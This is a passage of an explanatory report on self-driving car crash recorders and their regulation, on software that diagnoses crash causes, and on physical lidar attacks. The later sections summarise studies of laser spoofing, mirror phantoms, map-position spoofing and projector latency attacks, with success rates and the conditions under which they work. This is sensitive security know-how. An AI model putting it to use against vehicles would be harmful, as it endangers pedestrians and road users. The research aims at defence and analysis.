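But these arguments don't justify losing the data. A rule could leave planning data out of the standard record and still require the manufacturer to preserve its engineering log and a working copy of the software whenever the DSSAD triggers. The log's format could stay proprietary, and an end-to-end system would preserve whatever data it has. Investigators would start with the standard record and request the log if they found a mismatch. The event list would also prove that a log should exist, which would have helped the Key Largo plaintiffs when Tesla said it had no snapshot.

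### How much data this is

Suppliers welcomed the UN rules but criticised the recorder. *Shaping the standard*, a statement from the European suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that compulsory storage of non-essential data could inflate cloud storage costs, overcomplicate vehicles and cause "severe compliance bottlenecks", but gives no figures. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the preamble to the draft of GTR 26 also acknowledged a lack of data on costs.

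A rough estimate helps to show when the objection is justified. The table makes these assumptions:

- The ADS tracks 50 objects with ten numbers each, plus 50 numbers about the car itself, ten times a second. Each number takes 4 bytes.
- The planning data consist of three predicted paths for each object, with 30 points per path, and one planned path of 50 points for the car. They also update ten times a second.
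- The car has eight cameras producing 1920 × 1080 images 30 times a second. Compressed video takes 8 megabits a second per camera, and uncompressed video takes 1.5 bytes per pixel.
- One lidar produces 1.5 million points a second at 16 bytes each.
- The car drives for eight hours a day.

| Data saved | Per second | 14-second clip | Continuous, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and vehicle motion | 22 kB | 0.3 MB | 0.6 GB |
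| Predicted and planned paths | 368 kB | 5 MB | 11 GB |
| One camera, compressed | 1 MB | 14 MB | 29 GB |
| Eight cameras, compressed | 8 MB | 112 MB | 230 GB |
| Eight cameras and lidar, uncompressed | 770 MB | 11 GB | 22 TB |

A car that triggered a recording once a week and saved compressed video from all eight cameras would accumulate about 6 GB in a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. Extending the window to 10 seconds on each side of the trigger would raise that to about 8 GB. Storage cost is therefore a weak reason to object to short clips or to leave out planning data, which would take a little over a third of the space of one camera's compressed video.

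A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis continuously saving all its compressed video would produce about 690 TB a day, and uncompressed sensor data would take almost a hundred times as much storage. CLEPA's warning about cloud costs would be reasonable if a regulator required logging on anything like that scale. A sensitive near-miss trigger could also bring a recorder somewhat closer to continuous logging, but that is a reason for caution about triggers more than about images.

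To save the 7 seconds before a trigger, the car must record constantly, holding the latest data in temporary memory and overwriting the oldest. Compressed video from eight cameras needs only 56 MB of this memory, but the car must compress it continuously. If the compression runs on the same processors as the driving software, it could delay driving decisions, so a separate video-compression circuit would be safer. The 7 seconds after the trigger may be harder to guarantee, because a severe crash can destroy cameras or cut their power. In February, the UN group agreed on wording for power and communication failures.

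Regulators answered complaints about this kind of burden most clearly in a parallel dispute over EDRs. Industry representatives opposed raising the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten. The regulators said that accident reconstruction needed the higher rate, and the group adopted it in March 2026. By the estimate above, even recording every object and every vehicle measurement ten times a second takes less than a third of a megabyte per clip, so the regulators had the better case on storage. The estimate doesn't include the cost of redesigning and testing the hardware, which may be suppliers' main concern.

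### Who can read the record

Chen and Hynd expected the UN rules to require a DSSAD to keep its data for a set period, let authorised parties retrieve the data in a standard format, prevent tampering and protect personal information. Separate UN rules cover the car's cybersecurity more generally.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, complained that the draft would give data to "authorized entities" without defining them or stating what legal process they must follow. Under the draft, some data, including locations, might also be available through the car's infotainment system, which the Alliance considered a privacy risk. The concern is fair, since a passenger, a thief or a later owner could use the same screen. An event data recorder (EDR) avoids this problem by saving less. One EDR rule, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, excludes location,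 information about the driver, and the date and time. A DSSAD needs at least the time, or investigators could not match the events it records to video from a street camera or to a remote agent's reply.

Access through the car also works better for private owners than for people hit by a robotaxi. When the company that operates the car also owns it, the owner's right to read the data does not help an injured pedestrian, who depends on a regulator, the police or a court being among the authorised parties.

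The Alliance also worried about lawsuits. It argued that recorder data, safety cases and incident reports would together create extensive evidence, and that American courts would give plaintiffs unusually broad access to it. It asked for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in court. That request has some merit, because engineers who fear being quoted at trial may write less candidly. The case for protecting the recorder data is much weaker, because the data show what the car did regardless of anyone's opinion. Despite its objections, the Alliance urged the United States to vote for GTR 26.

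The drafters left much of the interpretation to a separate guidance document. The UN forum received it in November, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adoption. If Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January, approval authorities may have to start applying it before they agree on what some of its terms mean.

A record also has to survive the crash. In February, the UN group couldn't agree on fire-resistant storage. A Dutch proposal in November would have a new group consider how EDR data could survive a fire, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Sending a copy to the manufacturer's servers would protect the data from fire, but Tesla's handling of the Key Largo snapshot shows the danger of treating that copy as the only one that matters. An independent body could hold the uploaded copy instead, but that body would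 become a valuable target for intruders.

### Other rules and the British investigators

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, already requires a DSSAD, but that recorder essentially just logs events such as takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres. It can show whether the human or the software was driving when a car hit a lorry, but not whether the software had detected the lorry. The time series in the new rules is the main advance for explaining crashes.

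China has its own recorder standard, and its rules on automated driving in general may go further than the UN's. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January that the country was basing a national regulation on the draft of GTR 26, with additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer selling in both China and Europe may therefore have to meet two specifications, even though the UN aims to harmonise them.

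Britain has thought more than most countries about who would use the record. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Arnold and Perren, 2022) proposed three parallel investigations for the government. The police would look for offences by humans, such as the driver of another car. A regulator would check whether the self-driving car had met the safety claims behind its approval, and could impose penalties. An independent body, modelled on Britain's air accident investigators, would look for causes without assigning blame and publish lessons for the whole industry. Arnold and Perren wanted this body to investigate every collision involving a self-driving car at first, then focus on patterns as cases accumulated.

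The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to do this blame-free work. They could fill a gap in the regulator's investigation, where Arnold and Perren expected the manufacturer to do most of the work of finding the cause, with help from the operator. This is efficient because the manufacturer understands the software, but it gives the company under investigation the first chance to explain itself. An inspector could use the DSSAD record to check whether the company's account fits what the car detected and did. To check the company's explanation of why the car acted as it did, the inspector would need the engineering log and someone other than the manufacturer who can read it.

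## Software that finds and explains the cause of a crash from its recording

An inspector who has the engineering log must still work out which of its thousands of entries explain the crash. Most of what happens in the seconds before a collision is irrelevant. In Tempe, for example, the Uber car's plan to slow for a right turn had nothing to do with Elaine Herzberg. Calling an event a cause is a counterfactual claim that the crash would not have happened if the event had been different.

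This definition is too broad, because leaving the car in the garage would prevent any crash. A useful test is to find a small change that prevents the crash but leaves the events leading up to it almost the same.

An error in one module can also make another behave oddly. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to pass. The prediction software had wrongly forecast that the vehicle would move into the car's path. This made the planner look overcautious, so an engineer who stopped investigating there would have repaired the wrong module.

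Two programs from 2024 automate part of the search for a crash's cause. ACAV compares what the car planned with what then happened, and ROCAS re-runs the crash in a simulator with changes. Both run on separate computers after the crash, so they don't slow the car's driving software.

### ACAV: comparing the plan with the outcome

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) starts with a recording of the messages between Apollo's modules. Its program divides the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and describes the road layout, the nearby road users and the car's plan in each frame. It starts a new segment when the plan changes, or when the other two descriptions change together. It always keeps the last segment before the crash, but discards any other segment in which more than 80% of the frames are uneventful, with no junction, crossing or stop sign nearby and no road user who matters.

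This removed 62% of the recordings and kept 94% of the frames that the researchers' own rules marked as safety-critical. Keeping only the last 8 seconds preserved 83% of those frames, and keeping only the last 4 seconds preserved 72%. A window of about 7 seconds, as in the April draft of the UN rule, would have lost roughly a sixth of the critical frames in these simulated crashes.

In its second stage, ACAV uses rules from California's traffic laws and driver's handbook to flag suspicious frames, such as one in which the car decides to overtake at a junction. For each flagged frame, it draws a graph of time against distance along the car's path. The car's planned motion appears as a curve, and another road user appears as a block showing which part of the path it occupies and when. If the curve enters a block, the plan leads to a collision.

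ACAV draws each block twice, once where the prediction software expected the road user to be and once where the later part of the recording shows they went. It then makes these checks in order:

| What the graph or recording shows | Event that ACAV returns |
|---|---|
| The prediction software marked the road user as one to ignore | Wrong priority |
| The plan avoids the predicted block but enters the real one | Wrong predicted path |
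| The plan enters a block near a risky decision, such as overtaking | Wrong driving decision |
| The decision was reasonable, but the plan still enters a block | Unsafe speed plan |
| The plan was safe, but the car did not follow it | Loss of control, such as a skid |

For one crash, ACAV cut a 17-second recording to 4 seconds. The car had overtaken one vehicle at a junction after misjudging the priority and path of another. By the time it predicted the second vehicle's path correctly, it was less than 14 m away and travelling at 39 km/h. It decided to give way, but would have needed about 15 m to stop at 4 m/s², a plausible deceleration on a wet road. ACAV listed the wrong priority, the improper overtaking, the unsafe speed and some skidding, with the time of each.

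Sun and colleagues tested ACAV on 110 simulated crashes. It found causal events in 103, and the researchers checked these events by replaying the recordings. The other seven crashes were minor scrapes. ACAV listed loss of control in all 103 because every crash took place in rain or snow. Skidding may well have contributed to many of them, but ACAV never re-runs a crash on a dry road to see whether it would still happen. It identifies mistakes that fit the crash without testing whether correcting them would have prevented it.

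For a second test, Sun and colleagues planted eight faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 crashes. ACAV identified the planted fault in 1,064 of them, or 88%. It did better with prediction faults (96%) than with planning faults (86%), which often produced two or three related events at once. The researchers treated an event as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. Duration is a weak guide, since a brief error at the wrong moment can cause a crash. The planted faults were also blatant (one made the software ignore every other road user), and the researchers acknowledge that they don't represent real faults. The researchers don't report ACAV's running time.

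### ROCAS: changing the crash until it stops happening

ROCAS tests counterfactuals directly. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, divide a cause into a trigger outside the car and a setting inside its software. If C stands for the settings and W for the surroundings, the program looks for the smallest changes ΔW and ΔC that meet these conditions:

crash(C, W) = yes

crash(C, W + ΔW) = no

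crash(C + ΔC, W) = no

ΔW identifies the trigger and ΔC identifies the setting. To exclude trivial answers such as parking the car, the positions in the new run must also stay close to the original ones until shortly before the crash.

The search has four steps:

1. ROCAS converts the recorded positions of the car and other road users into simulator coordinates and runs the driving software there to reproduce the crash.
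2. It changes the surroundings, for instance the speed, angle or colour of a vehicle, the traffic lights or the weather. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most promising candidates, favours small changes to objects near and in front of the car.
3. It compares the modules' messages in the crash with those in the new, crash-free run to find which module diverged first.
4. It changes settings within that module until the crash no longer happens.

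In one crash, Apollo mistook a slow-moving car for a stationary one. The prediction messages diverged after 4.5 seconds, the planning messages after 7.0 and the control messages after 7.1, when the crash occurred. Because the prediction messages diverged first, ROCAS searched the prediction module's settings.

The search would be impractical without the third step, because Apollo has 1,114 settings and each trial requires a simulator run. Narrowing the search to one module removed 86% of the settings on average, but the fourth step still took 76% of the running time. A brute-force search across all the modules found nothing within 12 hours.

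Feng and colleagues took 144 simulated collisions and emergency stops from earlier studies and sorted them into 12 types. ROCAS found a trigger for every type, and for ten types, covering 137 of the cases, it found the setting that earlier research had confirmed. Three types account for 116 of the 144 cases, so the sample is less varied than it may appear.

The remaining two types showed that the software lacked a feature, so changing a setting could not fix them. In one, other vehicles hit the car from the side or behind. In the other, a car with no feasible route wandered into kerbs or vegetation.

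### A collision prevented by one number

In one of the collisions, Apollo was driving straight through a junction while another car turned left into its lane. ROCAS found that the collision didn't happen if the other car travelled at 4 m/s instead of 6 m/s. Lowering a setting called "yield_distance" from 5 m to 2 m also prevented the collision, but raising it to 10 m did not.

The setting is the gap that Apollo is meant to leave when it stops to give way. A larger gap can keep the car from giving way, even though it sounds safer. Feng and colleagues found in the code that a larger gap moves the planned stopping point closer to the car, and that the planner rules out giving way if the car can't stop by that point.

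In an invented example, Apollo is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 m to stop. The other car will enter its path 16 m ahead.

| Gap setting | Distance to planned stopping point | Can Apollo stop there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 m | No | Collision |
| 5 m | 11 m | No | Collision |
| 2 m | 14 m | Yes | Apollo gives way |

Reducing the gap setting prevents this collision, but it may not be the best repair. With the setting at 5 m, Apollo could still have stopped before reaching the other car's path if it had braked anyway and accepted a smaller gap. A planner that did this would also work at other speeds and distances.

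A second case shows more clearly that a setting can be a cause without being the right thing to change. An open-source system called LAV stopped suddenly in a roundabout because a red truck ahead looked a little like a red traffic light. The software put the probability that it should brake at about 0.2, above its braking threshold of 0.1. Either removing the truck or raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop. In a related case, ROCAS prevented a needless stop by raising the threshold to 0.9, but a car with that threshold might drive through real red lights. Feng and colleagues found that the new settings worked better than the old ones on 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes, but such similar scenes are a poor test of how the car treats a genuine red light.

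Sometimes the fault is in the code rather than a setting. In another case, Apollo hit a truck that was sliding on a wet road, and ROCAS prevented the collision by widening a safety margin. This led the researchers to the code that used the margin, but they had to read it and use their own judgement to find the mistake. Apollo assumed that the truck was pointing in the direction it was moving. When the researchers used the truck's actual angle instead, Apollo stopped in time.

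This kind of explanation can also make cars more resistant to attack. Feng and colleagues kept only cases that someone could exploit by arranging the car's surroundings, so repairing one of these faults removes a way to attack the car. Until the company repairs the fault, however, attackers can learn from a published explanation which object to put in front of the car.

### Turning driving data into sentences

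A list of timed events or the name of a setting is of little use to a passenger, a juror or an injured pedestrian. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) generates ordinary sentences from structured data that list what the car is doing and the type, position and action of each road user nearby.

The method trains a decision tree, a branching series of simple conditions, to predict the car's action from these data. Suppose a small tree checks first whether the traffic light is red and then whether a pedestrian is on the crossing. If the light is green and a pedestrian is crossing, the tree predicts "stop". For a factual explanation, the program follows the branch to that prediction, drops conditions that had little influence and puts the rest into a sentence, such as "The car stopped because a pedestrian was on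 the crossing." For a counterfactual explanation, it finds the nearest branch that ends in a different action and reverses the condition where the two branches divide, which gives "The car would have kept moving if no pedestrian had been on the crossing."

Anyone can check how the program got from the tree to the sentence. But the tree only imitates the vehicle from outside, and in one test it predicted the vehicle's action correctly only 75% of the time. Omeiza calls the results approximate explanations and accepts that their faithfulness is uncertain. The counterfactual sentence is also a weaker claim than one from ROCAS, because it means only that the tree's output would have been different. Nobody re-runs the scene to find out what the car would have done.

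For these reasons the sentences are not yet suitable as evidence, and Omeiza places incident investigation outside the scope of the method. In *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic. They imagine a collision between two cars turning left at a junction and suggest that a stored history of explanations could show which car made the wrong decision. They didn't test the idea, and it would work only if the stored explanations were faithful.

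Omeiza also studied which kinds of explanation help people most. In an online experiment, 101 people in Britain looked at image sequences of 24 traffic scenes and imagined riding in a self-driving car. Four groups saw the same images, each with a different type of caption. "Why" captions gave a reason for the car's action, "why not" captions explained why it had not done something else, "what if" captions gave the outcome of an action, and "what" captions only described what the car was doing. Everyone then answered 30 multiple-choice questions about scenes without captions and rated the explanations they had seen.

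| Caption | People | Average score out of 30 | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |

The "why not" group scored highest overall and did significantly better than every other group at identifying who had broken the road rules, which is close to what a crash investigator or juror has to do. Yet people gave the "why" captions higher ratings, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with their scores. How satisfying an explanation feels is therefore a poor measure of how much people learn from it. The captions didn't increase trust in self-driving cars, and most measures of trust fell slightly.

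The advantage of "why not" captions may have come from their content, because for near misses and collisions they emphatically restated the relevant road rule. The scenes showed unfamiliar signs and right-hand traffic, so British participants had to learn some of the rules from the captions before being quizzed on them. The experiment also provides little evidence of how well the decision-tree method works, because Omeiza wrote the captions by hand from a template.

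### Where replay can mislead

Two runs of the same driving software can differ even when nobody has changed anything, because the modules run in parallel and small timing differences can change which data each module has when it acts. When ROCAS compared the two runs of the crash with the slowly moving car, the prediction messages differed by about 29% before the point of divergence and by about 31% after it. The program therefore has to detect a small, lasting shift among a lot of ordinary variation.

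Chance can also make an irrelevant change look like a cause. Suppose an unaltered replay ends in a crash six times out of ten. If an investigator changes a setting that has no effect, a single replay will still avoid the crash 40% of the time, but five replays will all avoid it only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Investigators therefore need to run both the original and the changed version several times, which multiplies the most demanding part of the work.

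The simulator is another source of error. Feng and colleagues used simulated crashes because companies keep real crash data to themselves and physical experiments cost too much. Their recordings took only about 30 MB for 30 seconds, roughly as much as compressed video from one camera, because the simulator redraws the scene. If investigators used this method on a real version of the roundabout incident, the simulated truck would have to cause the same error in the software as the real one, and they would need the original images to check that it did. If the recording contained false sensor data, the simulator might reproduce a vehicle that never existed.

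Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran into related problems in *Bug2Scenario*, which uses the cause of one simulated failure to generate further test scenes. They list simulator instability and incomplete or conflicting evidence about causes among the remaining reasons for failure.

Crashes with several causes are even harder to explain. Suppose the prediction software fails to account for a cyclist until late, and the planner also brakes too gently to stop in time even with an early warning. Correcting either fault alone would not prevent the collision, so a test that corrected one fault at a time would wrongly rule out both. ROCAS can change several settings together, but only within the module it has selected, so it could miss this combination.

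It also checks only whether a crash happens, not how severe it is. It would not count Uber's one-second braking delay as a cause of the Tempe crash, because without the delay the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, only more slowly.

A graded measure may suit such cases better. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) estimates how strongly each surrounding vehicle affects a dangerous situation. In one scene, the values for two vehicles were 0.04 and 0.73, and in another they were 0.61 and 0.15. The second pair suggests a main contributor and a minor one, a difference that a yes-or-no answer would hide. The accuracy of these values depends on the causal model used to calculate them.

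End-to-end driving models limit what any of these programs can find. ROCAS can still identify an external trigger, but such a model has no separate modules to compare. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) applies a version of the external test to a learned planner in the CARLA simulator, removing each object from the scene in turn and measuring how the driving changes. This can show that a parked van affected the car's path, but not what inside the model caused that effect.

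These methods need more data than the law requires cars to record. ACAV needs the predicted paths and priorities of other road users, which the UN's standard record apparently leaves out. When Sun and colleagues adapted ACAV to Autoware, the messages had no fields for priority or for decisions such as overtaking, and ACAV could no longer detect two of its five types of event. ROCAS needs a working copy of the driving software with its exact settings, which usually only the company has.

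### Newer tools and industrial incidents

*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists counterfactual simulation and deliberate changes to scenes and software among the field's methods. Some of the newest tools have language models reason about the recording instead, which avoids the computation that simulation requires.

HINT, a program built by Zheng and colleagues, uses AI agents to propose a faulty module, check the proposal against the recording and judge whether each anomaly is the original fault, a knock-on effect, a response to another fault or a coincidence. The agents then compare what a piece of code does with its intended behaviour in the design documents. On real Apollo bugs, HINT's top five suggestions included the faulty class, a unit of code, 77.8% of the time. That narrows the search a great deal in a module with more than 29,000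 lines. But design documents are often incomplete, and HINT fills the gaps by inference, so a wrong guess about the designers' intentions could make sound code look faulty.

The research closest to real crashes involves driverless mining trucks. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of AI agents on 12 solved incidents from Volvo's autonomous haulage business. Volvo's engineers receive such incidents from simulations, test tracks and customers' sites, and many involve an unexpected stop or similar fault rather than a collision. The system starts with a short written report and a recording of several gigabytes. Conventional software picks out unusual signals, a language model condenses them into a timeline, and up to five agents separately look for causes using different methods.

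In one incident, a safety check stopped a truck that was tilting on a ramp with its dump body raised during a rollover test. After a remote restart, the truck finished dumping its load while still tilting just as much. The agents found that the restart had created a new copy of the safety check, which reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and the truck had finished dumping before then.

The group of agents included the faulty file among its top three explanations in 10 of the 12 cases. A single agent with the same model and tools did so in 8, but the difference could be due to chance. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the group and $0.94 for the single agent, both very small compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

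The accuracy of the explanations is less certain. Two Volvo engineers who knew the actual repairs judged the three leading explanations for each incident. One engineer accepted at least one explanation in 9 cases, and the other did so in only 4. In 3 cases, the agents identified the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted their account of what had gone wrong. The timelines were more dependable, and neither engineer rated any of them misleading.

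Crash investigators often get their first explanation from someone involved. Seegers and colleagues also dealt with this problem, by giving the reporter's theory to only one agent. In one case, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp in some runs and drove onto it in others, and the reporter blamed the speed control. The single agent, which had seen this theory, followed it and missed the fault. An agent that had not seen it found that a brief burst of speed had switched off the search for dangerous terrain. In another case, only the agent that had seen the reporter's theory found the correct explanation, so discarding it would also have been a mistake. Investigators could treat a manufacturer's account the same way, giving it to one team to test while another works from the recording alone.

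Nobody re-ran the incidents to test the agents' explanations, although Seegers and colleagues suggest doing so in future. Volvo's recordings and code are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the study. The timeline also depends on software that flags departures from normal behaviour. If the cause is a missing message or a wrong value within the usual range, the timeline may not include it.

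## Laser and mirror attacks on lidar: what deceives the car and what the log shows

Software that explains a crash from a recording relies on the recording to show the road as it was. An attack on a lidar can make the log wrong about the road even when the log is complete and authentic, because the false scene enters through the sensor, before any software or recorder handles the data.

### How false light becomes a false scene

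Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, a study of attacks that use mirrors, give the standard formula for turning the travel time of a lidar's laser pulses into distance:

distance = speed of light × travel time ÷ 2

Light takes about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to travel from the lidar to an object 20 m away and back, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm. The lidar repeats this measurement in thousands of directions to build a three-dimensional set of dots called a point cloud. Software then looks for shapes such as cars and people in the point cloud.

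A basic lidar cannot distinguish its own reflections from another laser's pulses, so an attacker can overpower the real reflections with stronger pulses. By timing the pulses to match the lidar's scan, the attacker can place false points at chosen distances to form a wall or vehicle that isn't there. Sending many untimed pulses instead scatters the real points to random distances, so a pedestrian's outline is no longer recognizable.

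A mirror attack needs no laser, because it redirects the car's own light. The light bounces off the mirror, hits another surface and returns by the same route. The lidar assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, so it places the surface behind the mirror:

measured distance = distance to mirror + distance from mirror to surface

If the mirror is 4 m from the lidar and a wall is 5 m from the mirror, points appear 9 m away in the direction of the mirror. If the mirror deflects the light towards open ground, anything behind the mirror disappears from the point cloud.

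False points can also mislead a car about its own position. Many self-driving systems locate themselves by scan matching, sliding the latest point cloud over a map or earlier scans until the two line up. A false wall, or a gap where a real wall should be, can make the wrong alignment fit best.

In early experiments, getting false points into a lidar was easier than making the software treat them as an object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes several attempts to replay recorded laser attacks against Baidu's Apollo software. None produced an obstacle, because a real car about 7 m ahead fills a much wider angle and produces many more points than the attacks did. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes an attack meant to create a false vehicle 5 to 8 m ahead, close enough to trigger hard braking,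 and proposes software defences.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Until recently, physical tests used targets that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h, at ranges of up to 15 m. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested faster cars from much farther away. They put their laser equipment beside a rented private road. A pedestrian also stood beside the lane, 10 m nearer to the approaching car. A human drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards them at up to 60 km/h. The equipment could aim at the lidar from 110 m away.

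The researchers tested two recent lidars with different detection software. One had pulse fingerprinting, which varies the interval between paired pulses so the lidar can recognise its own light. The table gives the results at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Detected without attack | Attack success | Detected without attack (fingerprinting) | Attack success (fingerprinting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
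| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The result for the lidar without fingerprinting is alarming because the car could detect a pedestrian too late to stop. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop, plus 1.7 m for a 100 ms delay before braking. It would hit the pedestrian at about 17 km/h if they stayed hidden from the lidar until the car was 20 m away, and at about 46 km/h if they stayed hidden until it was 10 m away.

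For the lidar with fingerprinting, the attack's 50% success rate at close range (20 to 30 m) is little evidence that it had an effect, because the software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without any attack. Farther away, where the software normally worked well, the attack clearly succeeded.

No driving software controlled the car in these high-speed tests. To test driving software, Sato and colleagues used a small vehicle running Autoware at much lower speeds. It stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h when attacked. In another test, a false wall appeared while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, and it stopped and stayed stopped for as long as the attack continued. The vehicle detected obstacles by grouping points from a single older lidar. The experiments show that a laser can hide a person from a fast-moving sensor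 and that such an attack can make a slow self-driving vehicle crash, but nobody has demonstrated both in the same test.

### Moving the car on its own map

An attack that makes the car misjudge its own position affects more than one that hides a pedestrian, because the car uses its position to look up everything on its map, including lanes and traffic lights. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked three common scan-matching programs. They looked for places where most of the useful landmarks lie in one direction, because a single laser can then corrupt most of the data used to locate the car. Open areas are more vulnerable than streets with buildings on every side.

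For the physical test, the researchers fitted a lidar to a ground vehicle and attacked it outdoors from up to 50 m away. They then compared the path each program calculated under attack with the path it normally calculated.

| Scan-matching program | Average error when the laser removed points | Average error when it added points |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
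| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's main result, errors above 4.2 m for all three programs, applies only to attacks that remove points. Even the smallest error in the table is far larger than the 0.29 m that takes a car to the lane line on a local road. But the researchers assumed that the vehicle followed a known route and located itself by lidar alone. They also limited the lidar's range to 50 m, which left fewer landmarks for locating the vehicle.

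The ranking was different in simulation, where added points generally did more damage than removed ones. On the real vehicle, the equipment could inject points into only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers. This is a good reason not to treat simulated attack rates as forecasts for the road.

The 2025 paper suggested that combining lidar with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, might give some protection. A follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), moved the false wall between scans in steps small enough that the software still accepted it as a match. In simulated attacks on recorded drives, the share of trials with an error of at least 3 m rose from 22.8% with a fixed wall to 87.2%. Two of the three programs attacked already used inertial data, so the results weaken the case for inertial sensors as a defense.

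The reported success rates were also nearly 100% in a physical test, done indoors with a sensor rig resembling a small robot. Each rate came from running the software 100 times with different random starting values, not from 100 separate laser attacks. The test confirms that the attack can work among plenty of landmarks, but gives little evidence of how reliably someone could carry it out against a car in traffic.

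### Phantom cars made with mirrors

Yahia and colleagues tested mirror attacks on a Kia Soul running Autoware with a roof-mounted lidar, in a car park and on a road next to it. With the car stationary, they placed a mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 m away. The cone vanished from the point cloud at every mirror angle they tried, and Autoware marked the space as free. They did not let the car drive at the hidden cone, so this part of the experiment shows only a perception failure.

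Other mirrors made the lidar detect points where there was no object. Autoware labelled the cluster of points "unknown" with the smallest set of mirrors and a car with larger sets, at 65% and then 74% confidence. When the software was driving at 8 km/h, the vehicle stopped for the phantom. Depending on the angle of the mirrors, the phantom appeared either well before a turn or only when the car was a few metres away, in which case the car stopped abruptly.

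The rear-end collision in the paper happened only in the CARLA simulator. The simulated car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the vehicle behind ran into it. The researchers added the false points using formulas fitted to their outdoor measurements. The vehicle behind kept its distance by a simple rule, and a more cautious follower might have stopped in time.

### Where an error dies out and where it grows

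Zhang and colleagues, whose survey covers 121 papers, follow errors through the whole driving system. For a hidden pedestrian to cause a collision, an attack has to get through roughly these stages:

1. The false light defeats the lidar's own checks and removes enough points.
2. The cameras and radar do not supply enough evidence to restore the pedestrian.
3. The gap lasts long enough for the tracker to drop the pedestrian, since trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection.
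4. The planner chooses a path through the apparently empty space.
5. The pedestrian reappears too late for the car to stop.

Researchers have tested the second stage least. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey, researchers tested only four on a system that combined several kinds of sensor. Sato and colleagues argue that combining sensors is far from a sufficient defence, because driverless cars rely heavily on lidar and the other sensors have weaknesses too. They may be right, but their Autoware test didn't include a camera that could have contradicted the lidar.

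In the third stage, the attack must keep working over successive scans. A car at 60 km/h takes 0.6 seconds to go from 30 m to 20 m away, during which a lidar running at ten scans a second makes six. If each scan were independent, an attack with a 96% success rate per scan would hide the pedestrian in all six about 78% of the time. At 50%, it would do so less than 2% of the time. Real scans are not independent, and one stray detection may not be enough for a tracker to confirm a pedestrian, so these figures only illustrate how quickly an attack with a moderate success rate becomes unlikely to succeed in every scan.

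Production software adds further obstacles that a laboratory copy may lack. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo smooths the movement of objects before predicting their paths and may not predict a path for an object that is barely moving. This would block an attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out.

Errors can also grow as they pass through the system. The survey team changed a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle" in recorded driving data. After half a second, the tracker had discarded the vehicle's history, much as Uber's software did with Herzberg's, and the software no longer predicted the vehicle's path. In another trial, the team shifted the self-driving car's estimated position by less than a metre, and the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. The researchers inserted these errors themselves, so the trials show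 what an attack could cause if someone could first produce the error physically.

### Attacks that make perception late

An attacker can interfere with a car without changing what it detects. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that give a system so much extra work that its answer comes too late. The answer may still be correct, so a monitor that checks only accuracy can miss the attack.

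Camera software is vulnerable because it first proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, then compares them in pairs to remove duplicates. The number of pairs among N boxes is:

N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

100 boxes form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500, so ten times as many boxes can mean about a hundred times as many comparisons. Tracking adds more work because the software has to match each new detection against recently lost objects.

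In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a projector to cast patterns onto surfaces around the road, which produced many short-lived phantom objects. Most never appeared in the software's final list of objects. In physical tests across several perception systems and computers, the average delay was 2.5 seconds, or 25 times a 100 ms budget. A car travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) covers 33.5 m in that time.

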